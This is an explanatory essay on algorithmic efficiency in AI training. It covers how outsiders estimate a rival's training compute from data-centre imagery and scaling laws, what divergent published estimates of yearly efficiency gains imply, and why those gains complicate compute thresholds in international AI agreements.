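# Algorithmic Efficiency as the Largest Unknown Between Training Compute and Model Quality

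## How training compute is turned into an estimate of model quality

Algorithmic efficiency is how much model quality a developer gets from each unit of training compute, the arithmetic done to train an AI model. It depends on the network's design, the training procedure, the data and any further training after the initial run. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ widely in quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, noted in its newsletter that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 of 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects.

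Algorithmic efficiency matters most to people who cannot examine a model directly. A government may have no access to a rival's best models, but it can estimate how much computing hardware the rival has and reason from there. Chips and electric power give an estimate of training compute. Multiplying that by a factor for algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which indicates a rough level of capability. Analysts have workable tools for the first and last steps, but the efficiency factor is largely guesswork, so they have to ask what range of capability is consistent with a known amount of compute.

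### From buildings to operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

Outsiders start by estimating a data centre's power from its cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that the chips draw leaves the building as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans on satellite images, estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and divide by an overhead factor to get the power that reaches the computers. They then divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server, to get the number of chips. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor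 of 1.4 of the true value.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling towers to estimate a capacity of 286 megawatts across four buildings, and blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour to help identify which buildings were running. No image shows the chips, so they inferred the number of each type from Huawei's sales, assuming four months from sale to use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

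A count of chips still has to become a training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives the site a peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts the usual share of peak speed, called utilisation, at 30–50%. Suppose Huawei gave the whole site to a single run for ninety days at 40%:

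1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a large assumption, because satellite images do not show who rents a data centre or how the tenants divide it. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, which typically runs at half the speed, would also halve the result.

Where a developer publishes the size of its model and of its dataset, there is a shorter way:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which it trains. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND for the whole training run.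 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also tripled the initial 2 FLOP to account for the backward step. It ignored attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, because attention usually takes less than 10% of the total. The rule is a good approximation; a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) came to 1.12 times the rule's estimate.

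Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to several open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters, but only 13 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its total is lower, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

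The reliability of such a figure depends on what the developer disclosed. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 in either direction when the inputs are public, 10 when analysts had to fill a serious gap, and about 31 when the estimate rests on little more than plausible ranges, as it does for GPT-4. Analysts can also estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute is known. This works only if the model's developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. These estimates therefore can't be used to measure efficiency, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from any study of how scores relate to compute.

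### Scaling laws

Compute predicts quality because of scaling laws, regular curves that researchers fit to families of models built alike at different sizes. Quality here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, loss falls along a smooth curve. One well-known example is the Chinchilla law of 2022. With the constants that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use for it, the law reads

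L = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^0.154

No model can achieve a loss below 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. The other term shrinks by only about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.845 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.811 at 5 × 10²⁵. It assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text.

Governments care about what a model can do, not small differences in its loss, so the last step is to estimate capability from loss or directly from compute. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because their scores tend to follow an S-curve, staying close to chance for small models and flattening again near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, works better. Epoch AI treats capability on this kind of scale as roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase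 in compute adds about the same number of points. Developers can also train towards the benchmarks, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Each of these curves applies to a particular training method. When a developer finds a better method, the curve moves to the left and the same quality needs less compute. The size of that move is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old method with compute C.

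Suppose f equals 5 everywhere. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with the old method now takes 2 × 10²⁴. Equivalently, a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have required 5 × 10²⁵ with the old one. That 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain f. If the old method followed the Chinchilla formula, the new method would lower the developer's loss from 1.845 to 1.811 with the same training compute.

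If f is constant, the two curves run parallel, 0.7 orders of magnitude apart. But some gains grow with scale, so f is not always constant. The analyst then has to read f at the old method's compute (5 × 10²⁵ in the example) rather than at the compute the developer spent. If the old method's curve levels off, no amount of compute lets it match the new method above that level, and f is undefined there. Effective compute also needs a named reference method, since the same run has a different value against a 2020 recipe than against last year's.

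As methods improve, the compute needed for a fixed quality falls, and researchers quote the pace as either a halving time or a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year. An eight-month halving time is therefore a gain of 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold, a year. Gundlach and colleagues quote this pace from an earlier study of language models between 2012 and 2023. A threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, and a tenfold gain to 3.6 months.

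Small differences in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress produce large differences in the estimate. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer whose methods are eighteen months out of date needs 2.8 times the compute to match the quality of a model trained with current methods. It needs nearly 5 times as much if efficiency doubles every eight months, and 32 times as much if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Published rates range from under twofold to tens of times a year.

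### What belongs to the efficiency factor

Architecture, data, post-training and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) all contribute to the efficiency factor. Gundlach and colleagues measured some of these contributions by swapping one component at a time in a small transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. AdamW, a standard optimiser, gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. For parts that are hard to test on small models, they used estimates from the literature of at most 2 for mixture-of-experts designs and, with much less confidence, at most 3 for better data selection.

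Multiplying separately measured efficiency gains can overstate their combined effect. The separate measurements predicted a gain of a factor of 21.7 from replacing an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, with a modern transformer, but the measured gain was a factor of 7.9. An analyst who multiplies the gains from a rival's known techniques will probably overestimate the rival's efficiency.

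Post-training, the training that follows the initial run on general text, is harder to account for. Its arithmetic counts as training compute, and any gain beyond what the reference recipe would have achieved with the same compute counts as efficiency. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and learns from their scores, each token needs one pass to write it, one pass through a reference model for comparison, and an ordinary training step. The same rule gives 2 + 2 + 6, or 10 FLOP per parameter per token. However, very little data on post-training compute is public, and Epoch AI concedes that existing estimates of progress mostly reflect the initial run.

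The efficiency factor excludes hardware utilisation. A developer that keeps its chips busier gets more FLOP from them per day, but that gain is already counted in training compute. Flash Attention, a way of computing attention with less traffic to and from memory, is also excluded because it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, while better training recipes have no such limit. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had utilisation figures, the upward trend was slight.

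The factor also excludes compute used to run the finished model. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and longer working often improves the answer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, gives this as one reason why training compute cannot be a permanent proxy for capability, since a model can gain new abilities without a new training run. The boundary is a little artificial, because teaching a model to reason is post-training and counts towards the factor, while letting the finished model reason for longer does not.

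### Why outsiders cannot see the factor

A satellite can photograph the substation, backup generators and cooling equipment that a hundred thousand chips need. A training recipe is harder to observe. It consists of code, a table of settings, a list of datasets with their proportions, and what the engineers remember about what failed, and a person can carry it on a laptop or in their head. With better methods, a developer could stay under an agreed limit on compute and still build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Daley separates this problem from that of the clandestine cluster, which is a matter of detection.

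Developers used to publish many details of how they trained their models. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper, for example, lists parameters, tokens and total FLOP for each model. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies were most opaque about.

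This lack of disclosure affects the first half of the chain as well as the middle. Without N and D, analysts can't apply the 6ND rule, so they estimate compute from hardware instead. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. Hannah Ritchie (2026) is more pessimistic in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writing that no company has reported the compute behind any of the leading models, that almost none of those from the past year has even a rough outside estimate, and that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. The two views differ less than they seem to, because analysts can measure a site's capacity fairly well but usually can't learn how much of it went into a particular model.

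Even an exact figure for training compute would not show how efficient the training methods were. Two developers could run identical clusters for ninety days at the same utilisation, with the same electricity use and cooling, yet their models would differ fivefold in effective compute if one developer's methods were five times as efficient as the other's.

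## Three views of how much secret methods could matter

How much a fivefold difference like this should worry a government depends on whether a rival could achieve it in secret and how long the rival could keep it. Some researchers think methods improve so quickly that compute is a poor guide to capability. Others think compute is a usable guide because whoever has the most of it produces the best models. A third group attributes most of the measured improvement to better data and counting errors, so they think the unknown is real but has little to do with clever algorithms. Much of this work is about companies that compete in the open, and readers have to infer what it means for secretive states.

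### Methods improve too fast for a compute limit to hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and ban research into better training methods. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend this ban with an argument about algorithmic efficiency.

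Capability rises with both compute and better methods, so a limit on compute alone doesn't stop better methods from raising it. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, until they were monitoring consumer computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By the estimate they use, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump like it could arrive with little warning. They also worry that a successor to deep learning might need so much less compute that the limits would fail altogether.

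The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that these chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. After a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could produce an equally good model in eight months.

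Scher (2025), who helped write the treaty, has since concluded in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that methods improve much faster than this, at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He does not discuss the consequences for governance, but they can be calculated for the treaty, whose two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would come within reach of an unmonitored run after about four years at threefold a year, or about eighteen months at 20-fold. Both figures assume that research continues as before, which is why the treaty aims to stop it.

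The 20-fold figure describes catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Scher separates this from frontier progress, the yearly gain in the best capability that better methods would bring if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up progress can be faster because latecomers know the goal is attainable and can train on the outputs of stronger models. A government can therefore use his estimate to judge how soon a rival could match today's best models with far less compute. The estimate is much weaker evidence about how soon a rival could secretly overtake them, the outcome the treaty's authors fear most.

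Daley has a similar worry about a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. He considers hidden clusters and the accounting problem of runs split across several firms or countries. Better efficiency "changes the relationship between compute and capability", so it could defeat the agreement even if inspectors found every chip and counted every operation correctly.

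He still argues for monitoring training compute for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He also expects politics to shape any decision about whether better methods have made a threshold obsolete. During the nuclear test-ban talks, opponents of a ban could point to cavity decoupling, which muffles a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. An interval from 2 to 200 would let opponents of an AI agreement do the same.

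The idea that capability depends on more than compute predates both proposals and appears, for instance, in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere. MIRI accepts it too. It says compute tracks capability only roughly, though more closely when an agreement restricts research. It describes the 10²⁴ limit as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence within it using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. MIRI therefore expects even its own limit to work only while methods do not improve, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they have.

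### The best models still come from the most compute

Researchers who give compute more weight base their view on which models have led so far. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models by training compute, release date and developer, and attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They conclude that no single firm "(or country)" is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. They otherwise say little about countries, raising the question of whether others will catch up with the United States but leaving it outside the paper's scope.

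A second premise is that the best methods need scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that the largest historical gains grew with the amount of compute, so the developers with the most compute benefited most. They add that such a method may look unremarkable in a small trial, so a developer short of compute could fail to recognise it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent progress in methods would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. None of this is about rival states, though Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, a government that hides a modest cluster gets less value from its researchers' ideas and may fail to recognise some of the good ones.

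The remaining premise is that methods spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of its competitors' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. Of the works that favour compute as a guide, it deals most directly with national rivalry, since the developers in question are mostly Chinese companies under American export controls. The essay argues that a new technique closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the others, because equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

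Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute will out-invent the leaders. Experiments use most of an AI company's compute, so the leaders can run more experiments. They can also pay for the best researchers. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

Copying is more promising. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with few published details. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, and a company that learns of a method on the day of a competitor's release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

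Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It expects export controls and slow domestic chip production to keep the Chinese companies in that position for another two or three years. More compute may also start to lead directly to better methods, as companies with more of it run more AI systems on their own research. Epoch AI allows for an exception if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

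The case is weaker when the rival is a secretive state, for two reasons. First, its supporters disagree about how well secrets spread. Mertens and colleagues find lasting differences in efficiency between developers and suggest that methods may spread more slowly than often assumed. They can still rank compute first because the compute behind the top models in their data grew about 5,000-fold, which outweighs everything else. Two rivals at the same time might be only tenfold apart in compute, and then a lasting efficiency advantage of a few times would matter much more than the 80–90% figure suggests. Their data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models.

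The other weakness is that copying is mutual only among developers that publish, sell access to their models and hire each other's staff. A closed state programme could read the open literature, and query foreign models where it had access, while revealing nothing in return. Epoch AI says that closing the gap would require this kind of one-sided benefit. It is hard to judge from the behaviour of companies how large that benefit could be.

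Much of the apparent conflict with Scher and Daley disappears once we distinguish how developers rank from what they can build. Suppose every developer's methods become ten times as efficient. The order of developers by compute stays the same, so compute remains a good guide to who leads. But each developer can now train a model that was previously out of reach, and a treaty limit based on the old methods no longer works. The finding from Mertens and colleagues can therefore reassure a government that wants to know whether a rival is ahead, but not one that wants to know whether a rival can build a particular dangerous system.

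### Most of the gain is better data, and some of it is counted twice

Forecasters usually split AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model family whose architecture and training set-up are, he writes, practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits its data. Alibaba trained it on more text, and on text much more like the tasks used to test models, including large quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Leading developers also pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build replicas of websites for models to train on.

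Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He proposed a test that would train an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) have since run a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that the gain from data was about three times as large as the gain from changes to the model. Their runs were tiny, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

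Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees about data. He also thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought fairly little since 2018, apart from the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. That is hard to reconcile with a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is now about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures include engineering that outsiders already count as compute.

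In his example, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company may well record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods. But an analyst who counted the chips and assumed 60% utilisation has already included the engineers' work in the estimate of training compute, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it again. The same mistake can occur with new chips that work at lower numerical precision, if a company attributes to its methods a speed-up that the analyst has already attributed to the hardware.

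Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and is guessing at what Amodei meant. His warning is still useful, because outsiders who take an efficiency factor from a company's public remarks rarely know what the company counted in it.

None of these authors is writing about rival states. Byrnes is interested in how suddenly some future kind of AI might surpass people, but the arguments have fairly direct implications for an outside observer. Only the double counting makes the efficiency factor smaller. Better data is part of algorithmic efficiency as defined here, so moving a gain from "algorithms" to "data" doesn't change the factor, but it does change what a rival needs to achieve that gain. A good training dataset takes money, experts and often access to somebody else's model, so a rival that knows every published technique may still lack one. Buying or building one may also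 leave more traces than changing a few lines of code.

Developers can also choose training data to suit particular tasks. Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore reflects practice at whatever the benchmarks test, and the gain would be smaller on other tasks. This is a reason to assume a smaller efficiency factor when estimating a rival's general capability. But the factor could be larger for a state that wants one particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and chooses its data for that. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves much more compute for narrow capabilities than for broad ones. An estimate of general capability from compute could then miss the danger entirely.

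### The facts in dispute

These positions overlap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives weight to both data and methods that depend on scale, but leaves open whether either explanation fully accounts for the measured rates. It points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released almost six years later, look broadly similar in design, even though a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. The remaining disagreement is over four factual questions.

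1. How fast does efficiency improve? Rapid catch-up progress would mean that an agreed compute limit goes out of date within a year or two. For a rival that hopes to pull ahead in secret, the rate of frontier progress matters more, and it is harder to measure.
2. Do the gains depend on scale? If the largest ones appear only in large training runs, a small hidden cluster can't obtain them, and a limit on compute also limits methods. If they work equally well in small runs, the limit offers no such protection.
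3. How much do developers differ, and how long do their methods stay secret? Compute can rank rivals only if differences in efficiency are small or short-lived. A developer that takes in other people's methods and releases none of its own is the hardest case.
4. How much of the gain comes from data, including data that other developers' models produce? The larger the share, the more an outsider can learn from a rival's spending on data and its access to foreign models, and the less from the talent of its researchers.

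## How fast efficiency improves, and why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how quickly training methods improve range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. After three years, a developer could get about four times as much from the same chips at the lower rate, and more than 200,000 times as much at the higher rate. Some of this gap reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because researchers measured different things. Nearly all of them start by comparing how much compute it took to train equally good models in different years.

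### Retraining to an old standard

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the first well-known estimate in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source models released after AlexNet, the network that led image recognition in 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year over seven years (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses the corresponding pace, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, as its historical reference. On a translation task, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 design with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

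The researchers trained the models themselves, so their compute figures are reliable. The weakness is their choice of performance threshold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the measured pace can vary about tenfold depending on the threshold. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to have saved little. The old design may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, and then the newer methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. Governments worry about hard targets, so a rate measured at AlexNet's level is a poor guide for them.

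### Fitting one curve to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues avoided choosing a threshold. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They began with the full form of the Chinchilla law, which treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let the effective size of a model and its dataset grow with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

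N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

A later model therefore counts as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. The fit finds the values of p and q that best explain the models' losses. Because models from the same paper tend to be alike, the main fit uses at most three from each paper, which leaves out about 50 of the 231. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) each year.

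The researchers tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

That interval was too narrow. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, has since reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that updated data widen it to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, with the central estimate unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the older interval, which it gives as 2-fold to 6-fold and attributes to a 2024 study.

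Compute and methods improved together throughout the period, so the fit cannot easily separate their effects on the loss. The preferred rate also implies a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, yet the dataset contains no direct example of a saving even half that size. The study covers only the initial training run, in years before reasoning models existed.

### The cheapest model at each level

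Scher's estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 and needs no scaling law. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that had reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

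GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model in the data to reach the level of 20, with a score of 21.5. Of the 51 models that reached it, Scher fitted the line to eight, from GPT-4 to a model released in July 2025. The line falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed fell about 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold over the 28 months.

The result depends heavily on which compute estimates are included. Scher used those that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". If only the confident ones are used, GPT-4 is excluded, the line starts in July 2024, and the rate at the same level rises to 40-fold. At the level of 10, this cuts the rate from 70-fold to 1.15-fold.

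Scher got usable slopes for twelve levels, with rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. He also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in his title. That average depends heavily on the level of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The median is the better summary because it would barely change without that level, while the weighted average would fall to about 25-fold.

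As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models whose size and training data are public. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³, and did better on benchmarks. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers and used about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training.

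Scher's own forecast of 20-fold a year is a judgement close to his median. He treated the slower fall in the price of running models as a small reason to favour lower rates.

### Separating compute from methods on a common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and used it to estimate the rate in several ways. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve, which depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together gives each model a capability, C, without any information about its date or compute. The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

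C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They had three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They could then calculate b for every other model with a known compute. Among models that led the field when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

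e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This main estimate depends on k, which comes from twelve models made by one company. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a rate of 4-fold a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. The researchers could not explain why extra compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 so little. Because k divides the exponent, a modest error in k becomes a large error in the rate.

Other analyses of the same data give different estimates. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date together gives 20-fold, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40, but the effects of compute and methods are still hard to separate because the two rose together. Fitting lines through the models that used the least compute in narrow bands of capability, much like Scher's approach, gives a median of 10-fold and a range from 2 to 400. Estimating k from all the models at once, without accounting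 for release date, lowers the rate to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes the effects of both.

### A race with the model and data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is closer to an experiment. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, and the fastest run wins. Every record comes with its code and training log. Gundlach, who also led the work on the origin of algorithmic progress, analysed the records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), using AI models to estimate how many operations each run took.

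The race's starting point reproduces a 2019 model, so Gundlach spread the total gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years and got 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Engineering that only made the chips work faster added a factor of 1.1, though the starting code was already well optimised. So Byrnes's worry about counting such engineering twice matters little here.

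Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of about 10 and bring the rate to 2.2-fold. This estimate is much less certain because OpenAI never published how many passes it made through GPT-2's training text, and because the comparison uses a single benchmark that the newer data may happen to suit.

The estimate also depends on the dates chosen. All the records date from 2024 or later, and the same 30-fold gain over two years would be more than fivefold a year. Seven years is the fairer period because many of the ideas behind the records are older than the race, but choosing it is still a judgment. Some of the tricks may also work only on this one small model. More importantly for a modern developer, the race leaves out post-training and any method that needs a larger model. The 1.6-fold figure is therefore better treated as the rate of improvement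 in designing and training small models than as an overall rate.

### Where the estimates fall

Several other figures lie close to the original threefold:

- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3.5-fold. They measured capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.
- Ho worked out a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold from the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.
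- Dario Amodei's guess, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, was about fourfold in 2025.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

The last of these concerns the cost of running models. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer, so its agreement with the training figures may be partly coincidence.

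After reviewing this literature in February 2026, Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess is higher than the 2024 study's estimate mainly because he wanted to include post-training. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range |
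|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (updated) |
| Scher, median of levels | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× across levels |
| Scher, weighted average | Same | 57× | same |
| Scher, forecast | Catch-up over the following year | 20× | 2–200× |
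| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main | Leading models, mostly initial training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | All models with known compute | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct | Cheapest model in each band of capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed size and data | 1.6× | none |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of task completed | about 3.5× | 2–40× |
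| Amodei | Unspecified | about 4× | none |
| Ho's judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Catching up and pulling ahead

Most of these numbers describe catch-up progress. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it is the amount the best models would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. One way to estimate it is with the formula C = k ln F + b. If compute stays fixed, capability rises by as much as b does, about 0.3 units a year on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On this estimate, better methods alone would have produced slightly more than half of that progress.

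The frontier figure also varies less across the three Llama families. It ranges from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, while the catch-up rate ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold because converting units of capability into compute depends on k, which is uncertain.

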